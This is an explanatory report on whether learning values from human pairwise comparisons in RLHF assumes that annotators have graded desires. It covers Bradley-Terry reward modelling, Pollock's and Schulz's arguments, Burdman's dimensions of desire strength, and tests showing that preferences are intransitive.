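# Does learning values from human comparisons presuppose graded desires?

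## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgements that one response is better than another. People who compare or rate responses to produce training data are called annotators. An annotator might read a question that a user could ask, such as how to tell an elderly father that he should stop driving, and two answers to it. One answer is a frank list of arguments and practical steps, while the other dwells on how the conversation is likely to feel. The annotator clicks on the frank one. From many such clicks, a developer builds a numerical score for responses, then trains the system to produce responses that score well.

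It is less obvious what the click is evidence of. Perhaps the annotator wants each answer to some degree, and clicked on the frank one because her desire for it was stronger. Or perhaps she prefers the frank answer to the gentle one, but has no separate attitude to either that would explain the preference. Philosophers disagree about which of these describes human motivation in general. Their disagreement matters in practice for the training procedure, because its scores look very much like measured strengths of desire. Does the procedure require such strengths to exist? If they don't, what could a developer still learn from the clicks about what people want?

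### From clicks to training

The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three parts. The developer first collects comparisons, in which a language model produces two responses to the same prompt and an annotator marks the one she prefers. In the standard version, the developer doesn't ask her how much better it is.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, or score. The developer adjusts it until the responses that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores.

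In the last step, the developer trains the language model against the reward model, whose scores take the place of the annotators' judgments. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version.

Before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare short segments of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics, and trained a predictor of reward on the answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that annotators often cannot tell how to put a number on the success of a single example, even on a coarse rating scale. Comparisons were therefore attractive in good part because they were convenient, and a developer can use them without any theory of what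 wanting is.

Annotators compare responses two at a time, but the reward model gives a number to each response on its own. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) read this as a substantive assumption that preferences are comparisons derived from some more basic quantity. It is unclear what that quantity might be. They note that AI researchers use "reward" for how desirable a state is in itself, for how useful it is as a means, and for a biological signal that drives learning. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) warn that the foundations of RLHF mix together costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing. We therefore can't tell from the word "reward" whether the number stands for a desire.

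### What a click may express

An annotator's click may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard procedure depends on the assumption that annotators have preferences about the responses and that the task captures them. They describe a spectrum of cases. At one end is the non-attitude, an answer given only because the task requires one, as when an annotator with no view has to rate a routine greeting. Further along is the preference a person constructs on the spot from whatever is salient, which might have been different under another wording or setting. There are also artefacts of measurement. If the instructions say "choose the more helpful answer", one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In the case of the elderly father, these two will choose different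 responses even though they disagree only about what the word means. The last case is the genuine preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is plausible for many tasks where one response is clearly better.

Even if the click expresses a genuine preference, "preference" can mean several things. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, observes that English speakers can ask about a preference without using the word. They may ask what someone would choose, what she likes more, or what she judges to be the better option, and the answers can differ. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, borrows Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. Jill prefers the wine in the sense that it attracts her, and the water in the sense that she is on balance moved to choose it. Fanciullo calls the first a genuine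 preference and the second a behavioural one. (His "genuine" is narrower than that of Ghafouri and colleagues, who mean only that the answer expresses a real attitude.) An annotator who follows written guidelines may well be in Jill's position, clicking on the response that the guidelines favour while liking the other one better.

Some philosophers would give "preference" a single meaning. Hausman holds that preferences in economics are judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) contests this and denies that economics needs such an explicit definition. A less specific notion, which all these readings share, is enough for this report.

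### Preference, desire, order and strength

A preference is a comparative attitude, in which someone favours one option over another. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to distinguish preference from notions like "is desired", which evaluate only one item. A person can desire something without comparing it with anything else. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009), Nora desires tea, and so she tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of it pleasant, and notices her mind returning to it. She need not have considered coffee to desire tea in these ways.

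On the usual view, desires also vary in strength. A graded desire is an attitude, held with some strength, toward a single option or state of affairs. Theories of desire differ on what makes one desire stronger than another. It might be the pleasure that satisfying it would bring, or how good its object seems, but the typical answer is that the stronger desire is the one the person would act on if she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. From this we can learn which of two desires is stronger, but not by how much.

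The desire-based view holds that graded desires are basic and that preferences follow from comparing their strengths. The preference-based view holds that preferences are basic and do not derive from attitudes to single options. Fanciullo (2025) argues for the desire-based view in *Preference as Desire*, while Schulz (2015) leans towards the preference-based view in *Preferences vs. Desires*.

Economists have held both positions at different times. Until about the end of the nineteenth century, they largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they took a preference for X over Y to mean that X gives more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings, and preference became the fundamental notion. Frank Ramsey, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, later showed how to construct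 a numerical scale of utility from preferences between gambles. A utility of 10 on that scale summarises a pattern of preferences, whereas for Pareto's predecessors it would have been an amount of pleasure that explained the pattern. The score a reward model gives to a response can be interpreted in either of these ways.

Ordinal information in the data shows which option ranks higher, but not by how much. Cardinal information shows how large the differences between options are, relative to one another. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the standard example of cardinal information. The difference between 41° and 43° is the same as the difference between 27° and 29°, which we could not learn from a list of days ranked from coldest to hottest.

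Take two people, Ana and Ben, and three responses, A, B and C. Ana values them at 10, 9 and 1, and Ben values them at 10, 2 and 1. Assume that both always choose the response they value more.

| Pair offered | Ana (10, 9, 1) | Ben (10, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, by 1 | A, by 8 |
| B or C | B, by 8 | B, by 1 |
| A or C | A, by 9 | A, by 9 |

Ana's and Ben's clicks are identical. For Ana, B is nearly as good as the best response, and for Ben it is barely better than the worst, but asking more questions about these three pairs would not reveal this difference. Any three numbers in descending order, such as 3, 2 and 1, would fit the clicks equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes pairwise labels as yielding mainly ordinal information. It adds that common RLHF methods may pick up preference strength implicitly, since they assume that a larger difference in value makes a choice more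 predictable. These methods cannot infer how strong Ana's and Ben's preferences are, because each of them always makes the same choice on a given pair.

The difference matters even when a system serves only one person. If the system cannot be sure of delivering A, it has good reason to settle for B for Ana, but much less reason to do so for Ben. The difference also matters when one response has to serve them both. If their numbers share a common scale, moving from A to B leaves Ana slightly worse off and Ben much worse off.

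### Four kinds of basic attitude

Caring about the difference between Ana and Ben does not by itself require believing in graded desires. An attitude may concern one option or compare two and, independently, may or may not come in degrees. Combining these distinctions gives four candidates for the basic attitude behind a click.

| | No degrees | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| About one option | wanting the frank answer, or not wanting it | wanting the frank answer strongly or weakly (graded desire) |
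| Comparing two options | favouring the frank answer over the gentle one (preference) | favouring the frank answer over the gentle one by a lot or a little (graded preference) |

Desires without degrees are the weakest basis for comparisons. Someone who only wants or does not want each response can choose a wanted one over an unwanted one, but has no basis for choosing between two she wants. The logician Johan van Benthem defined preference in a way that allows more comparisons. A person prefers x to y when x counts as good, and y does not, among just those two alternatives. Since B can count as good beside C but not beside A, a complete ranking may emerge without degrees. However, "good" now depends on the other options available, so the attitude is no longer purely about one option.

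Graded preferences are the more important case for reward models. Suppose Ana has no attitude to responses A, B or C taken alone, but slightly prefers A to B and strongly prefers B to C, while Ben strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers B to C. Everything that separated the two of them is still there. We can score the responses 10, 9 and 1 for Ana, but 110, 109 and 101 or 0, −1 and −9 would do equally well, because the gaps are the same. If Ana has only graded preferences, all three sets of scores describe the same state of mind. If she has graded desires, they might describe three different ones, because strongly wanting all three responses differs from being indifferent to the best and averse to the rest.

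Graded preferences also need not fit together the way scores do. Someone might favour A over B by 1, B over C by 8, and A over C by only 3. No scores for A, B and C could produce those gaps, because the first two would put A ahead of C by 9. This pattern could not arise if the person's comparisons came from graded desires that kept the same strength from one comparison to the next.

Degrees of desire may also derive from a more basic attitude that has no degrees. Decision theorists work out how much a minimally rational person prefers one thing to another from many ungraded preferences.

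The

claim that RLHF presupposes graded desires has two parts: that the attitudes behind annotators' choices concern single options, and that those attitudes come in degrees. Evidence for one part is not evidence for the other. If annotators can reliably report that they favour one response by a wide margin, this supports the claim about degrees, but they may still have no attitude to that response by itself. Likewise, proof that people only ever compare options would not make it meaningless to speak of how strongly they prefer one to another.

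### Mathematics, mind and data

"Presupposes" is still ambiguous. The question may be about what the mathematics assumes. A reward model gives every response a number, so its designer must assume that the choices meet whatever conditions are needed for such numbers to exist. That alone doesn't require her to assume anything about the annotator's mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a utility function that merely represents someone's preferences from one that generates them, and the formula can be the same in both cases.

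The formulas may not help much with the separate question of what the mind contains. Schulz argues that the structure of rational choice theory, the formal theory that economists' models of choice come from, cannot settle whether preferences or desires are fundamental, and he looks at observed patterns in decision making instead.

Whether people have graded desires is a separate question from what the data can determine. Ana and Ben could both have definite graded desires, and their clicks on A, B and C would still not distinguish Ana's from Ben's. Conversely, with enough assumptions about how choices vary, a developer may derive precise differences in score from the choices of people who have no graded desires, only a tendency to pick one response more often than another.

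## Whether desires or preferences are basic in the mind

Decision theory can seem to support either the view that desires are basic or the view that preferences are. The theory assigns each outcome, on its own, a number called a utility. A rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utilities look like strengths of desire because each belongs to a single outcome. But Ramsey and his successors constructed utilities from preferences, which makes preferences look basic.

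Schulz thinks that the theory can't settle the matter, because anyone can rewrite it so that it mentions only comparisons. Take any utility function u and define a graded preference PP(A, B) = u(A) − u(B). This is the amount by which the person favours A over B, and it is negative if she favours B. To compare two acts, she considers each circumstance that might obtain and asks how much she favours what the first act would bring about over what the second would. She multiplies each answer by the probability of the circumstance and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, she chooses the first act. A sum of differences equals a difference of sums, so the total is always the expected utility of the first act minus that of the second:

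Σ p × PP(A, B) = Σ p × u(A) − Σ p × u(B)

Here p is the probability of a circumstance, and A and B are the outcomes of the two acts in it.

Suppose someone values a concert at 10, a dinner with friends at 9 and a pub quiz at 1. (Only the numbers are Schulz's.) She can have the dinner for certain, or toss a coin that gives her the concert on heads and the quiz on tails. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5.5, which is less than 9, so she takes the dinner. She would make the same choice using comparisons alone. She favours the concert over the dinner by 1 and the dinner over the quiz by 8, so relative to the dinner, the coin toss is worth half of 1 minus half of 8, which is −3.5, the same as 5.5 − 9. As long as people choose by expected utility, then, we cannot tell from their choices whether they started from desires or from graded preferences.

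Recovering utilities from her graded preferences requires a further assumption. We could set the quiz at zero and give every other evening the amount by which she favours it over the quiz, but the result predicts her choices only if her graded preferences fit together the way scores do. The preference-based view doesn't require this, which makes it easier to explain intransitive choices, one of the observed patterns that incline Schulz towards preferences.

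But the extra freedom makes consistency harder to explain. If most people's comparisons do fit together, a believer in graded desires can explain this by saying that the strength of a person's desire for each outcome stays the same from one comparison to the next. Someone who takes preferences as basic has to add consistency as a further assumption.

### Pollock's storage argument

The limits of memory might settle the question if the formulas can't. John Pollock was a philosopher who also wanted to build artificial rational agents, so he cared about what a finite mind could store. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he argues that basing a person's values on her preferences is "computationally impossible". He gives the argument in detail in an earlier paper, *Evaluative Cognition*.

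Pollock's argument begins from the fact that people have to evaluate combinations of outcomes. A plan has drawbacks and side effects as well as a goal, and someone deciding whether to adopt it has to consider them together. Suppose that 60 simple outcomes matter to her and can occur in any combination. That makes 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. (Pollock prints a larger figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) For comparison, he cites an estimate that the human brain can store around a billion bits. If preferences were basic, and she had to be ready to compare any two combinations, she would need a ranking of all of them.

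Pollock's count of 2⁶⁰ entries already leaves out everything to which she is indifferent. If she cares about having dinner with friends but not about the colour of the tablecloth, dinner with a blue tablecloth can take the same place in her ranking as dinner and needs no separate entry. On figures that Pollock thinks are closer to real life, the ranking would have at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe.

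If she ranked only the 60 simple outcomes, she couldn't always work out the combinations when she needed them. Suppose our concertgoer has two free evenings, and can spend them on either the concert and the quiz or the dinner and the film. On Schulz's numbers, the dinner and the film total 17 and the concert and the quiz total 11, so she should choose the dinner and the film. But her ranking records only that the concert comes first, followed by the dinner, the film and the quiz. The ranking would be the same if the four were worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, and then she should choose the concert and the quiz, by 11 to 5.

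According to Pollock, she needs a number for each simple outcome, which she can add up as required. Sixty numbers then replace a ranking with 2⁶⁰ places, and in the more realistic case about 300 numbers replace one with 2³⁰⁰. She still has preferences on this account, but she computes them from these numbers rather than storing the whole ranking.

Adding separate values doesn't always give the right total. In Pollock's example, a friend offers someone a bowl of vanilla ice cream if he eats a dill pickle first. Ice cream is worth much less after a pickle, so the sum of the two values would be too high. Pollock therefore treats addition as a default. When it fails, the person stores a value for the combination that overrides the sum. If the ice cream is worth 5 and the pickle 1, but the pickle followed by the ice cream is worth only 2, then the ice cream adds 1 after the pickle instead of 5.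 The method saves space only if such exceptions are fairly rare.

The contrast is sharper for quantities that vary continuously. An ice cream cone in someone's hand is worth more to him than one on the moon, and there are infinitely many distances in between. A ranking would need a place for a cone at each distance, whereas a store of numbers can hold a formula that relates value to distance.

Although Pollock's argument favours attitudes to single things, he doesn't think that desires are basic. He describes a woman who longs to travel abroad because she expects to enjoy it. When she goes, the flights bore her and she hates the food, and we would think her irrational if she still wanted to travel as much as before. Her desire depended on a prediction about what she would like. Liking something also doesn't guarantee desiring it, since Pollock reports that he always enjoys skiing but rarely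 feels any desire to go. He looks for the source of a person's values in what she likes when she has it, a view he compares to Bentham's. But a liking still concerns one thing and has a degree, so Pollock is on the desire-based side in the broad sense of "graded desire", which covers any attitude of that form.

### Whether graded preferences can do the same work

Schulz replies that the argument shows the need for degrees, and that graded preferences have them too. Our concertgoer can compare her two weekends without assigning a value to any evening. She favours the concert over the dinner by 1 and the film over the quiz by 7. Since 1 − 7 = −6, she should choose the dinner and the film. The difference between the totals, 11 − 17, is also −6. The ranking failed because it lacked cardinal information, which a graded preference supplies as well as a graded desire does.

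This answers the argument about storage, but it relies on addition in two places. Both sides assume that the value of a weekend is normally the sum of what its evenings contribute, and both can store exceptions like the pickle. Only the preference-based version also requires the gaps between outcomes to add up consistently.

Suppose they are not, because she finds it especially painful to watch a film while a concert is on, and so favours the concert over the film by 10 instead of 2. If she compares the weekends evening by evening, the result depends on which events fall on the same evening. With the concert opposite the dinner and the quiz opposite the film, she gets 1 − 7 = −6 and chooses the dinner and the film. If her friends swap the two nights, so that the concert is opposite the film and the quiz opposite the dinner, she gets 10 − 8 = 2 and chooses the concert and the quiz. Some people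 may well choose like this, but they cannot rely on a small store of graded preferences to give them one settled view of the two weekends.

If the gaps are consistent, a different problem arises when the combinations differ in size. Suppose she must choose between the concert alone and both the dinner and the film. With the original values, the concert is worth 10 and the other two together are worth 17. Subtracting 10 from each value makes the four evenings worth 0, −1, −2 and −9 and leaves every gap between them unchanged. But the concert alone is now worth 0, while the dinner and the film together are worth −3. Her graded preferences among the four evenings therefore don't settle which option she should choose.

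She could settle it by also comparing each event with its absence. If she favours having the dinner over not having it by a margin of 9, and the film over no film by a margin of 8, she can add these margins for combinations of any size. The table shows what each way of storing her attitudes would require with 60 outcomes, assuming that values add and gaps are consistent.

| What she stores | Entries | Combinations she can compare |
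|---|---|---|
| A ranking of every combination | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | all |
| A ranking of the single outcomes | 60 | few |
| How much she wants each outcome | 60 | all |
| How much she favours each outcome over its absence | 60 | all |
| How much she favours each outcome over each of the others | 1,770 | those of equal size |

A human brain could easily store even the 1,770 pairwise gaps. Storage requirements don't favor either the third or the fourth row, since both contain the same 60 numbers.

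It is hard to say what distinguishes those two rows. A defender of desires could suggest that wanting dinner with a strength of 9 is nothing more than favouring dinner over no dinner by 9. A defender of preferences could reply that what we call wanting was therefore a comparison all along. The two would disagree about something observable only if the strength of an attitude varied with what the person was comparing. On the desire-based view, her desire for dinner should have a strength of 9 whether the alternative is no dinner or a film. If the strength regularly changes with the alternative, the comparison seems to explain something that a fixed desire cannot.

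Pollock and Schulz both suppose that people do this arithmetic or something equivalent, but people may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many everyday decisions are too hard to solve optimally, and that people seem to get by with various rules of thumb. Someone who always picks the weekend with the single best event needs only a ranking of the four events. She will choose a weekend worth 11 over one worth 17, if the numbers mean anything in her case. Pollock could fairly call that a bad way to decide, but he was asking how a rational agent could work. To train AI systems, we need to know how actual annotators decide, and they might use rules like hers.

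Annotators also judge responses they have never seen before, so they can't have stored an attitude of either sort towards them. At best they have attitudes towards features of responses, such as frankness or warmth, and combine these as they read. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a point about AI systems that is much like Pollock's. A bare list of comparisons would take up a vast amount of space and give little guidance in a new situation, so a useful representation of someone's preferences has to be compact. They don't think it follows that each option should get one number. A system could store several numbers for each option, one for each thing the person cares about, or a range instead of an exact figure. These are also compact, and they allow for cases where the person has no settled preference.

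### What the strength of a desire is

Even if people have graded desires, someone who claims that a reward model measures how much annotators want things needs to explain what quantity the numbers 10, 9, 8 and 1 represent. Pollock avoids this question by defining value as whatever people's comparative assessments of plans and goals measure. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) argues that a desire can be strong in several distinct respects, none of which is more truly its strength than the others.

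According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is a motivational one, which ties desire to action. Someone can want a yellow mango without trying to get one, if there are none in the house and she can't face going to the shops, so the theory has to tie desire to a disposition to act rather than to action itself. A stronger desire would then be one that more strongly disposes her to act.

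We can't simply infer a desire's motivational power from what people do. Burdman notes that a desire may motivate someone strongly, yet she never acts on it because another desire is stronger. Other desires can be strong in some sense but have little or no motivational power. A mathematician may badly want a conjecture to be true, and many people want a war to end while believing that nothing they do will affect it.

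How urgent a desire feels is an unreliable guide to its strength, though urgency is what many people notice first about a strong desire. Burdman borrows the case of a psychiatrist who is attracted to a patient but also wants to do right by him and keep her career. The attraction may feel much more vivid than her other desires, even if they are stronger. Urgency also depends on what a person expects to happen. In an experiment Burdman cites, smokers reported stronger cravings when experimenters had led them to believe they could have a cigarette soon. Burdman says that seeing his daughter again is one of the things he wants most, yet he barely feels the desire while writing a paper, because he is confident he will see her.

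The strength of a desire may lie in the pleasure that satisfying it would bring. A burst of joy at a promotion sometimes reveals how much someone wanted it, when she had been telling herself that she didn't care. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in almost all decision making, although he thinks that desires of this emotional sort are quite distinct from goals. Burdman challenges the idea that pleasure fully explains desire by describing a depressed friend, who may still want you to do well at work even if she can't feel any joy when you do. Pollock's traveller expected great pleasure from going abroad but got little, so anyone who measures her desire by pleasure has to say whether the expected or the actual pleasure counts.

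The remaining traditional candidate for what makes a desire strong is how good or important the person judges its object to be. But people can want what they think is bad, as a man who believes he deserves nothing good may strongly want things to go badly for him. Infants and animals also seem to have desires, though they probably don't make value judgements. One theory avoids these difficulties by placing the evaluation below the level of judgement. On this theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it helps drive learning in the brain, and stronger desires shape learning more. Burdman accepts this as one respect in which desires can be strong, but not as the essence of strength. He adds that someone could believe the theory's whole account of learning and still deny that desires in the ordinary sense exist.

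Burdman adds that desires differ in how long they last and how often they come to mind. A pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries may have a strong craving for them one afternoon and never again. A student's desire to graduate may rarely be intense, but it lasts through years of setbacks and persists even while she sleeps. People with addictions can typically resist any one urge to use a drug, but the urges return so often that abstaining is very hard.

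A single number might be enough to predict an annotator's choice, because it could summarise whatever moved her to click. But it would then measure motivation, and we could not assume that it also measured importance or expected pleasure. If she clicks on the frank answer while liking the gentle one better, a higher score for the frank answer reflects her choice but doesn't show that she liked the gentle one better.

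Combining the dimensions into an overall strength would require exchange rates between them, such as how much felt urgency equals a given amount of judged importance. Burdman gives no rates, and thinks that only practical considerations make one dimension more relevant than another on a given occasion. It is also unclear whether each dimension has the kind of numbers that Pollock's arithmetic requires. We can count how many times a day someone thinks about an electric guitar, but it is much less clear what it would mean to add the felt urgency of one desire to that of another.

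Burdman argues mostly from imagined cases, which show that the dimensions are conceptually distinct. He leaves open how closely they are linked in practice. If urgency, importance, pleasure and motivation nearly always rose and fell together, one number would summarise them decently, just as one figure can summarise a student's marks when students who do well in one subject do well in the others. A developer would need evidence about people to establish this, and cannot infer it from the fact that her model outputs one number.

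None of this is a reason to treat preferences as more basic than desires. Someone who prefers the frank answer "by a lot" may feel the difference keenly, judge it to be important, or be hard to move from her choice. Any of these can be true without the others, just as with single desires.

### Preferences built from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat neither desires nor preferences as basic. They hold that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. These preferences need not be constructed on the spot, as the ones Ghafouri and colleagues describe are. Desires are one input among several. A reason for choosing something may be a desire, such as the desire to avoid pain, but it may also be a judgement, such as that a film is artistic enough to be worth seeing, or an existing intention, such as to pursue a certain career.

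The complaint against preferences is that they rank one option above another without including the reason. Two annotators might both choose the frank answer about the elderly father, one because she thinks the family owes him honesty and the other because he likes the numbered steps. On the next question, they disagree over whether a frank but rambling answer is better than a tactful, well-organised one. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from their first choices alone, which were identical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing people's reasons, we are unlikely to extend their preferences to new cases in ways they would endorse.

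In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 82% let preferences stand in for values, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The sample probably favoured preference-based work, because it was drawn from papers citing four well-known works, three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback. The people classifying the papers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. They agreed little more than half the time on whether it recognised one basic value or many, and on whether its account of values was rich or thin, so the figures on those two points are much less reliable.

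Smart and colleagues go too far in also claiming that anyone who trains AI systems by optimising preferences is committed to the view that human values are, among other things, individual, static and reducible to a single dimension. A developer can use a utility function merely to represent annotators' choices. But if most papers include no account of what values are, readers can't tell whether the numbers are meant to summarise choices or to describe what people care about.

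As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages: Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. The annotator first evaluates the two answers separately for honesty, kindness, usefulness and whatever else she thinks relevant. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context. Finally, she uses the resulting preferences to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit can take over.

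The middle stage may fail to produce a preference. They give the example of someone who can either stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not think them equally good. If the annotation form gives her only two buttons, she will still click one. A model that assigns every option a single utility cannot represent her situation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

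Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their framework for modelling decisions as a direction for research, not as a tested result. It is also closer to the older views than it first appears, because they allow the first stage to produce either valuations of the options or rankings of them. If the annotator assigns each answer its own degree of honesty, and that degree moves her to choose it, she has something close to a graded desire for an honest answer. If she can only tell which of the two is more honest, her evaluation is comparative from the start. The dispute between desires and preferences therefore arises again for each of her values, and the answer could be different for honesty and for kindness.

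## How a reward model turns comparisons into numbers

To fit a reward model, a developer starts with a long list of records. Each contains a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response she passed over. For the question about the elderly father, the record would contain the user's question, the frank answer she chose and the gentle answer she passed over. The record doesn't show how long she hesitated, why she chose as she did or whether she thought both answers were poor.

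The same language model often writes both responses. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, the rejected response may also come from an earlier version of the model, a deliberately adversarial system or a human writer. The choice of sources determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If the two responses in every pair were equally frank, the clicks would carry no information about frankness.

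### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, r, and assumes that

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator comparing A with B chooses A. As the last expression shows, this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

| Gap between the scores | Probability of choosing the higher | Odds |
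|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99 to 1 |

Adding to the gap multiplies the odds. Each further 1.1 makes them three times as long.

The idea goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the impression a thing makes on someone varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and that when she compares two things, she picks the one that makes the stronger impression at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, and statisticians have since used it to rank sports teams. Duncan Luce's choice rule of 1959 covers any number of options and makes the probability of choosing one proportional to its value. Christiano and colleagues cited this rule when they trained their reward predictor in 2017.

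In sport, the formula describes teams that each have a certain ability but win or lose some matches by luck. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the early work on RLHF never explained what corresponds to luck when an annotator compares two responses. They propose that each response has a fixed true utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias, and that she always picks the response that then looks better to her. If the differences between biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, an annotator drawn at random will choose as the formula predicts. But they add that we could also derive the formula by putting the randomness in the act of judging. A 75% chance that A is picked might therefore mean that every annotator picks A three times out of four, or that three annotators out of four always pick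 it. The formula is the same in both cases, though only the first involves choice noise.

### Fitting the scores

The developer needs a way to measure how badly a set of scores fits the clicks. The standard measure, the loss, is for each record

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 75%, the loss is 0.29, compared with 1.39 if the probability is only 25%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

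Suppose that annotators compare A with B 100 times and choose A 75 times. If the two scores are equal, the average loss is 0.69. Raising A's score 1.1 above B's reduces the loss to its minimum of 0.56, because the predicted probability of A then equals the observed share. With a gap of 3, the loss rises to 0.80, because the model assigns A a very high probability and the 25 choices of B add heavily to the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes training a reward model as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the usual statistical method for predicting an outcome that has two possible values.

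*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* notes that real datasets typically have one comparison for each pair of responses. A single comparison isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose A over B. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing chatbots. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In the data for a reward model, N responses typically appear in only N/2 comparisons, far fewer than a developer would need to estimate N separate scores.

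The reward model therefore computes the score from the text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which the developer copies the language model and adds a final layer that outputs one number. Sun and colleagues compare this to the work of sports analysts, who can rate a new team from its players and funding before its first match. If annotators pick the franker answer in 75% of the many pairs that differ mainly in frankness, the network will learn to score frank answers about 1.1 higher. It can then score a frank answer that no annotator has seen. As a result, the gap between the scores of the two answers about the elderly father mostly reflects clicks on other questions, often by other people.

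Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the network's score differences approach the true ones. The proof assumes that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the features of the text, so it can't be used to show that annotators have such scores.

How well the scores carry over to new responses depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. A model trained on a dataset called SHP managed 78%, while two trained on datasets that emphasise safety reached only 74% and 75%, even though they separated responses by wider margins than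 the SHP model did. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to poor connectivity, meaning that the comparisons in the safety datasets did little to constrain the score differences that the test depended on. (The labels on the test pairs came from another reward model, not from people.)

### What the formula rules out

Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. The reward gaps between A and B and between B and C must then both be 1.1. This puts A ahead of C by 2.2, so the model must predict that annotators will choose A over C 90% of the time.

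This claim about annotators could be false, since logically they could choose A over C 80% of the time, or 60%, or even 40%. The 90% figure comes from the logistic curve, and Thurstone's bell curve would give 91%. But any model that gives each response a fixed score and adds independent noise of the same kind to each must predict at least 75%, so a true figure of 60% would rule out all such models.

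The fitting procedure will still produce scores. The table shows the best fit if the developer has equally many comparisons of each pair.

| Pair offered | Share who choose the first | Prediction of the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 75% | 62% |
| B or C | 75% | 62% |
| A or C | 60% | 73% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs, and collecting more clicks wouldn't help. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the choices don't fit the formula, training finds the closest approximation that does, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. When they trained models on 131,072 artificial comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points if the choices fitted the formula and 6.6 if they didn't.

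In the extreme case, the annotators' choices form a cycle. If they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time, then each response would need a higher score than the one it beats, which is impossible. The model's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would assign the same scores if the annotators had no preferences and clicked at random.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, say that statisticians almost always assume that score differences add up in this way, and rarely check. They devised tests of the assumption, mainly for comparisons with a numerical result, such as the margin of victory in a match. They found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams. They also prove that their tests can detect a failure only if the data include all three comparisons among at least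 one set of three items. A dataset where each response appears in only one pair has no such sets. To test the assumption directly, a developer would need annotators to judge every pair among several responses to the same prompt, many times each.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran a test of this kind on language models. They asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, which included judging jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should hit. They presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings. They tested the weaker condition, which in the example requires only that A beat C at least 75% of the time. It failed in nearly all cases, and differences in wording or order didn't explain the failures. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive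 rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

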